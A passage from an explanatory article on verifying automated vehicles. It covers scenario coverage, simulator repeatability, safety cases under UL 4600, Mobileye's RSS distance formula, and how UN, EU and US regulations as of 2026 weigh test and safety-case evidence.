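Coverage reports don't show situations that the plan leaves out. As a partial solution, Hollander proposes a growing public catalogue of scenarios, ideally maintained by the body that reviews companies' work. It would cover every bug that anyone had found or imagined. If somebody asked what a car should do about an approaching tsunami, the body would add a general scenario for advancing natural disasters. In the Uber post, he imagines a 2021 edition and a more comprehensive one in 2023. An auditor could compare each company's plan with the catalogue and ask about omissions, but this wouldn't uncover situations that nobody had thought of.

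The results are also only as reliable as the simulator. In Foretellix's *The “Synthetic Sensor Input” problem in AV verification* (2017), Hollander concedes that it is very hard to generate realistic camera, radar and laser signals that match one another. Many teams avoid the problem by giving the planning software a list of nearby objects directly, with some errors added. A billion such runs would reveal very little about whether the cameras can see a motorcyclist in the rain. Foretellix's *A Unified Approach to Simulation Trustworthiness in AV Development* still calls proving that simulation results match the real world "a critical challenge".

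Hollander proposes using several kinds of testing, including test tracks and street driving, and ideally running the same scenarios on all of them. He also lists the type of test among the things a team might record in its coverage. Regulators should require that record, because otherwise a company could fill the gaps in its difficult sensor tests with easy runs that bypass the sensors.

The developer controls the plan and also decides what counts as a failure. Hollander gives the example of a scenario run 2,000 times, with the car coming within 0.7 seconds of a collision in 50 of the runs. That may be good driving in a very hard scenario, but in an easy one it should probably count as an error. Even a crash isn't always the automated car's fault. So somebody has to write a formula that grades each run and set the grade below which the system reports an error. A team with 10,000 failing runs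 a night may sensibly report only the worst ones at first. If it never tightened that threshold, a regulator would see a misleadingly short list of failures.

Writing about AI models in 2026, Hollander recommended that the builder and the verifier be as independent as possible. In his LessWrong comments he praises the separate test teams at chip and vehicle companies, whose job is to find as many important bugs as they can. But those teams still work for the developer, so the independent reviewer in his January 2018 proposal is a better safeguard, provided it can examine the grading rules as well as the results.

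Such a reviewer would need considerable skill. Hollander wants the evidence in terms that regulators understand "(and perhaps dictate)", so that they don't need deep technical discussions about software or machine learning. That is realistic for checking whether a company tested left turns in fog, but much less so for judging whether simulated fog affects a laser sensor as real fog does. An authority without skilled reviewers might approve whichever report looked most thorough.

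Hollander acknowledges that his company, Foretellix, would gain from his proposal. An unsigned company page, *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, now advertises Foretellix's tools as a way to meet the new United Nations regulation. Colford also had an interest. He suggested that the first independent tests could be virtual, and he was head of policy at Applied Intuition, which sells simulation software. These interests don't invalidate the probability calculation, but they give more reason to doubt the claims about cost and practicality, such as how cheaply a regulator could audit the runs.

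### Why companies can't all run the same tests

Hollander thinks it is impractical to give every company the same 10,000 simulated tests and compare the results, though a regulator might prefer to do so. He thinks current methods can "barely" do this for a few simple tests.

One difficulty is that the vehicle makes its own choices, so two vehicles can start the same test and face different dangers. In an example from Hollander's January 2018 post, an automated car approaches a traffic light as it turns yellow, with another car close behind. If the automated car drives on, a third car accelerates into the junction across its path, but if it stops, that encounter never happens.

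The simulators differ as well. Some use machine learning to make the simulated drivers behave naturally, so a test can tell a driver to try to turn left as soon as possible but can't make it turn at an exact moment. Tests would be identical only if every company's simulators, scenario tools and simulated road users behaved exactly alike. Companies could switch to a simpler mode with scripted drivers, but doing so often would make their simulators much less useful. At the November 2018 workshop on OpenSCENARIO, participants discussed a "reference implementation", an official version for others to match. Hollander had the impression that nobody wanted to be responsible for it.

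He may be asking for more uniformity than a regulator needs. If two vehicles start from the same position and one slows down early enough to avoid the danger, the regulator still learns something useful about both, though not how the vehicle that slowed down would have handled the danger itself.

### Repeatability within one company

Hollander does insist on repeatability inside a single company's simulator. If engineers rerun a test with the same software and random seed (the number that determines the "random" choices), they should get exactly the same result. This demand is much easier to meet because nothing has to match between companies.

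In Foretellix's *Stuttgart impressions*, from June 2018, Hollander uses a large chip project to explain why simulators need to be repeatable. The team runs perhaps hundreds of thousands of simulations over a weekend, and about 1% of them fail. Software groups the failures that probably have the same cause and reruns a short example from each group with more detailed logging. Engineers spend the start of the week finding and fixing the bugs. If the simulator isn't repeatable, some of the failures disappear on the second run. Worse, when a test passes after a fix, engineers can't tell whether the fix worked or the run just went differently.

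Hollander found that many vehicle simulators had this problem. One cause was ROS, a popular open-source framework for robot software. Its parts run as separate programs, and the operating system can run them in a slightly different order each time. He proposed a version of ROS for simulation in which the seed fixes the order, and he offered technical advice and a small grant to anyone who would build it.

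Repeatability would also make an audit more useful. An auditor could choose a simulated run and watch the company repeat it. A different result would mean that either the simulator was unreliable or the record was wrong. This check wouldn't work on a test track, where exact repetition is impossible.

### Two readings of one scenario

Instead of identical tests, Hollander proposes giving each scenario definition two readings. A tool uses the active reading to try to cause the situation and the passive reading to recognise that it happened, and only the passive reading has to be the same everywhere.

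For a cut-in with a 12-metre gap, they might work like this:

- Active: place another car in the next lane, keep adjusting its speed to the automated vehicle's, and steer it across when the gap is close to 12 metres.
- Passive: search the record of the run for a car that was in the next lane and then entered the automated vehicle's lane ahead of it. Note the side it came from, the gap and the difference in speed at that moment.

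The passive reading records the cut-in that happened, even if early braking widened the gap. It needs only recorded positions and speeds, so it also works on test tracks and on recordings of ordinary street driving.

The definition has to be exact, because otherwise two companies could put the same event in different coverage bands. Suppose the other car takes 1.5 seconds from touching the lane marking to having its centre over it, while the gap shrinks by 6 metres per second. A tool that measures the gap at the first touch might record 21 metres, and one that measures it when the centre crosses would record 12.

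With a shared definition, a regulator could fairly compare which situations each company's vehicle had met, and how often. In his 2019 interview with Verpraet, Hollander went further, saying that a common language would make both "the meaning and outcome of independent tests" comparable. It would help much more with the meaning than with the outcome, because companies could still use simulators of different quality, more or less aggressive simulated drivers, and different grading rules.

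Even with the same simulator and the same grading, the outcomes can mislead. As an invented example, suppose a tool tries 100,000 times to create a 12-metre cut-in for each of two vehicles, and neither crashes except in cut-ins of that kind:

| | Vehicle A | Vehicle B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 12-metre cut-ins that happened | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Crashes | 500 | 100 |
| Crashes per cut-in | 1% | 2% |
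| Crashes per attempt | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Vehicle B looks worse when the regulator compares the cut-ins that happened, but it crashes only a fifth as often overall because it usually slows down before the gap gets so small. The regulator needs to see the attempts too. But Hollander's proposal lets each company's tool carry out the active reading in its own way, so one tool may do much more than another to force a close cut-in. Crash rates per attempt would be comparable only if both companies used the same tool, or if the regulator ran the tests itself.

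## Safety cases, UL 4600 and what current rules require

Hollander argues at the end of his December 2018 post on the Foretellix blog that regulation should start from the safety case. Even a regulator who audited a billion runs would learn only about risks that a company can test. He says the safety case sits above the verification plan and covers some matters outside it, though he admits that impatient people from the testing side, himself included, may be tempted to mistakenly dismiss "safety case" as a "fancy / bureaucratic name" for the plan.

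### The misplaced camera

His example is maintenance. Mechanics sometimes have to remount a camera on an automated vehicle and may leave it slightly crooked. The verification plan should have a prominent section on this risk, with many random scenarios in which a camera is misaligned within a defined tolerance.

Suppose the tolerance is half a degree (all figures in this example are invented). A camera that points half a degree to one side misplaces an object 60 metres away by about half a metre. The company runs millions of scenarios with cameras up to half a degree off, and the vehicle drives safely in all of them. Its fleet needs 2,000 camera remounts a year, and 1 in 200 leaves the camera more than half a degree off. Each year, then, ten cameras go back on the road outside the range the tests covered, and running the same scenarios another million times wouldn't reduce that number.

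The company could test larger errors, but at some point the vehicle will start to fail. It then needs a reason to believe that its cameras stay within the limit. Hollander wants the safety case to include the contract with the maintenance company, the procedures for remounting cameras correctly, and an explanation of why these are enough. The argument would look roughly like this:

- **Claim:** errors in camera mounting don't make the vehicle unacceptably dangerous.
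  - The vehicle drives safely when every camera is within half a degree of its correct direction. *Evidence: test results and coverage.*
  - Every camera stays within half a degree. *Evidence: the maintenance contract, the remounting procedure and measurements taken after each job.*

Engineers often draw such arguments as diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation, which Hollander thought was the most popular format.

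In March 2018, on the Foretellix blog, he had called a verification system the "central component" of any future safety framework, the one tying the others together. By December he had placed the safety case at the top of the framework. The two views are compatible, since most of the evidence in a safety case may still come from tests. In a press release, Foretellix (2019) advertised the coverage metrics "required to make a compelling 'safety case'" to regulators and others. For the camera, those metrics would support only the first half of the argument.

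### Expanding in stages

According to Hollander, companies that develop automated vehicles start with a limited operational design domain, restricted to certain areas, weather and times of day. As they gain experience, they expand the verification plan and the safety case to cover new conditions, then test those conditions, mostly in simulation. They let the vehicles drive in the new conditions only once they are comfortable with the results.

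The camera example shows why the company can't just add tests. If it wants to start driving at night, simulations might show that the vehicle can tolerate a camera error of at most 0.3 degrees in the dark. The half-degree limit in the maintenance contract would then be too loose, and the company would have to change the contract before the first night drive.

An article by the engineering consultancy Exponent (2026) warns that, after several expansions, the links between successive safety cases can become hard to follow if the framework behind them is poorly defined. An assessor may then have to re-examine much of the argument instead of checking only what changed.

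In his March 2018 post, Hollander argues that society has a moral duty to deploy automated vehicles once they are convincingly safer than some threshold. They would reach that threshold sooner for parts of Phoenix in good weather than for all of Boston in any weather. He warns that fatal accidents would continue even then. The United States has about 100 fatal crashes a day. If automated vehicles drove 10% of all miles and were ten times as safe as humans, they would still have about one fatal crash a day (100 × 10% × 10%).

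After each accident, people would ask whether the manufacturer had been negligent. A safety case written in advance would help answer that question, because investigators could check which of its claims had proved false.

### What UL 4600 asks for

A search found no remarks by Hollander that name UL 4600, and his 2018 argument predates the standard. Any agreement between his argument and the standard is inferred from what each requires.

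Philip Koopman, who gave the talk on Toyota's throttle that Hollander drew on, was a principal contributor to UL 4600. He explains the standard in *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, which he last updated in September 2021. UL 4600 is a framework that other standards fit into. Koopman expects most teams to use it with ISO 26262 or a similar American military standard, but it requires neither. It sets criteria for judging a safety case without dictating the case's form or the vehicle's technology. Developers can leave out topics that don't apply to their vehicle and add ones specific to it.

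Experts within the development team assess the technical substance of the safety case. An independent assessor mainly audits whether it is complete and traceable, meaning that a reader can follow each claim to its evidence. In the camera example, the assessor should notice if no records support the claim about maintenance. The team's experts, more than the assessor, would judge whether half a degree is the right limit.

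UL 4600 sets no maximum crash rate, minimum number of test runs or required coverage percentage, so the developer has to decide what risk is acceptable and defend that choice. The lack of fixed thresholds fits Hollander's view that a coverage figure means little without the plan behind it. But it also means that two companies could conform while accepting quite different risks, and a regulator would have no simple way to rank their vehicles.

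The standard also deals with the risk, in the camera example, that mechanics will not do what the contract says. It asks for safety performance indicators, measurements that help show whether the assumptions in a safety case are true, as *Safety Performance Indicator (SPI) metrics (Metrics Episode 14)* (2020) explains. A company could inspect cameras at random and record how many are outside the limit. If the safety case assumes no more than 1 in 1,000, and the first 1,000 inspections find five, the company would know before anyone had crashed that the assumption is almost certainly wrong. If the assumption were right, the chance of finding five or more would be about 0.4%.

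UL 4600 requires much less openness than Hollander calls for. The independent assessor can work for the developer, and the developer doesn't have to show the safety case to the public or to any outside body. The assessment report gives the degree of conformity but not the contents of the safety case. A developer could refuse the audits and public checks that Hollander wanted and still conform to the standard.

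Koopman himself wants more outside pressure than the standard supplies. In *Independence and Safety*, he argues that cost, deadlines and complacency always give people reasons to cut corners, so robotaxi manufacturers need independent oversight as well as good intentions. In testimony to Congress, Koopman (2023) urged the federal government to make companies follow their industry's own safety standards.

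### Formal rules and Mobileye's model

Hollander predicted in 2018 that regulation would probably combine process standards, such as ISO 26262 and SOTIF, with "perhaps formal components like RSS". Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, developed RSS (Responsibility-Sensitive Safety), a set of mathematical rules for driving. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed RSS partly to standardise the minimum requirements for every self-driving car.

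The model defines a safe state as one in which the car won't cause an accident, even if other drivers are reckless. It also defines the most aggressive evasive action the car can take to stay in a safe state or return to one. The software may issue only commands that keep the car in a safe state, according to Engadget's *Intel proposes a mathematical formula for self-driving car safety* (2017). Other rules cover right of way, road users hidden behind parked cars, and who must keep a safe distance after one car cuts in front of another, according to Mobileye's *paving the way toward safer roads for all*.

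The simplest rule gives the minimum safe distance behind another car:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − w² / 2B

Here v is the speed of the car behind and w is the speed of the car in front. The car behind takes time ρ to respond. During that time it may accelerate at up to a, and then it brakes at b or harder. The car in front brakes at no more than B. The formula takes the farthest the car behind could travel before stopping and subtracts the shortest distance in which the car in front could stop.

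If both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared, the safe distance is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. With b = 6, it falls to 22 metres. A regulator who adopted the rule would still have to choose values for ρ, a, b and B, and the guarantee would not hold on a road too icy for the car to brake at b.

Hollander wrote in a short post on the Foretellix blog, *On Mobileye's formal model of AV safety*, that the paper "has several issues, but is nevertheless an important start". His other posts suggest why he might have been both critical and encouraging. In one, he expects formal verification (proving mathematically that a system behaves correctly) to have only a limited role because automated vehicles are so complex and varied.

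In March 2017, Hollander discussed an earlier Mobileye design on the Foretellix blog. In that design, a learned system proposes a goal, such as moving into the left lane between two specific cars, and a conventional planner carries it out only if it can do so within safety constraints. Hollander liked this because the learned system could try bolder manoeuvres while the planner blocked the dangerous ones, but he doubted it solved every safety problem.

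A planner can follow the distance rule perfectly and still hit a motorcycle that the cameras missed. Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive and a co-author of the paper, acknowledged this gap. He said that under RSS, blame for a crash would depend on whether the car had made a sensing mistake, according to Xconomy's *Mobileye Sets Safety-Based Rules of the Road for Self-Driving Tech* (2018). So a company that adopted RSS would still need most of the tests Hollander recommends. Shashua had also said that Mobileye's merging method could be validated only in simulation, against realistic and sometimes reckless human drivers, and Hollander mostly agreed.

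The model didn't settle how safe a vehicle has to be overall. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) still called that question "unsettled".

### The rules in late 2026

The main United Nations, European and American rules combine these kinds of evidence differently.

| Rules | Fixed tests | Safety case | Audit of the developer's process | Coverage data |
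|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN lane-keeping regulation (R157) | Yes, a minimum set | A similar document, the "safety concept" | Yes | Not specified |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Yes, alongside other evidence | A similar document, the "safety concept" | Yes | Not specified |
| UN automated-driving regulation (R185) | Mainly the manufacturer's own tests | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| US federal rules | None yet for automated driving | No | No | No |

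R157 took effect in January 2021 and at first covered cars that keep their lane by themselves at up to 60 km/h on motorway-type roads. A later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes. The regulation includes both elements Hollander predicted, an audit of the manufacturer's safety processes and a formula, although the formula isn't RSS.

The formula applies to cut-ins. Under the 2020 text, the automated car must avoid a collision if the time to collision when the other car enters the lane is more than v/12 + 0.35 seconds, where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. The first term is the time to collision that a car needs if it brakes at 6 metres per second squared, and the second allows for a delay. The other car's sideways movement must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. If a car cuts in 12 metres ahead and is moving 6 metres per second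 slower, the time to collision is 2 seconds and the threshold is 0.85 seconds, so the automated car must avoid a collision. At a gap of 5 metres, the time to collision would be 0.83 seconds and the formula would no longer require it to.

R157 lets the testing organisation choose values such as speeds and run further tests, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to tune a car to the test. In October 2020, Foretellix announced a commercial test package for the regulation, which it had demonstrated with Mobileye. The package generated the required scenarios and varied their values widely, according to Foretellix (2020). It used RSS to check that the car didn't create dangerous situations and responded properly when others did. But RSS also controlled the car in the demonstration, so the car and the checker would have shared any flaw in the RSS rules, and the test could have missed such a spec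 bug. The announcement quotes Foretellix co-founder Gil Amid, not Hollander.

The EU adopted Regulation 2022/1426 in August 2022 for fully automated vehicles in certain uses, such as shuttles in a set area and automated parking. Authorities assess the safety concept, audit the manufacturer's safety management and test the vehicle. A manufacturer that relies on simulation must show that its simulations are credible, and Hollander's billion runs would need the same evidence.

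The EU text also gives an indicative target of 10<sup>−7</sup> deaths per hour of operation. At an average of 50 km/h, human drivers' rate in the US of 7 deaths per billion kilometres is 3.5 × 10<sup>−7</sup> per hour, so the target is about 3.5 times as strict. A fleet would need to drive around 30 million hours without a death to show with 95% confidence that it meets the target. A new manufacturer can't do that before approval, so it has to argue from other evidence, as in a safety case.

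UN members adopted R185 and a companion global technical regulation on 24 June 2026, according to *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), a notice from NHTSA, the American road-safety agency. UN regulations of this type usually take effect about seven months after adoption, so R185 would take effect in early 2027 unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object.

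The draft of the companion regulation required a valid safety case and a safety management system, and it covered the manufacturer's test methods and the monitoring of vehicles after release. This is close to Hollander's 2018 position that the safety case should come first, supported by test evidence. Foretellix advertises that R185 requires coverage, but NHTSA's outline of the draft doesn't mention coverage by name. A manufacturer whose safety case depends on scenario tests will have to show that it ran enough of the right ones, and coverage data is an obvious way to do so. Foretellix was on the team behind R185, but that doesn't show that Hollander's own proposals shaped the text.

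The United States voted for the global regulation, but the vote doesn't make it American law. NHTSA began work on a performance standard for automated driving only in March 2026. For now it relies heavily on crash reports. Between June and the end of 2025, companies reported 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving driver assistance. By July 2026 the agency's follow-up had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls.

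NHTSA controls deployment in stages for some vehicles. A manufacturer needs an exemption to sell a vehicle that doesn't meet every existing standard, for example because it has no manual controls. Under a process NHTSA announced in June 2025, the exemption can initially limit where and how the vehicle operates, perhaps to a small area at low speed, and the agency relaxes the limits as the system improves. This resembles Hollander's account of staged deployment, but NHTSA says the process builds on its own earlier exemption programme. A self-driving car that keeps its steering wheel and pedals and meets the existing standards needs no exemption, so these limits don't apply to it.

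A future American standard may move further from what Hollander wants. By law, it must be "stated in objective terms", and its test procedures must be objective too. In 1972 a federal appeals court interpreted this to mean that a test must be able to give identical results when its conditions are repeated exactly. By Hollander's account, only a few simple driving tests come close to that. So NHTSA may find it easier to require a short list of track tests than a convincing safety case.
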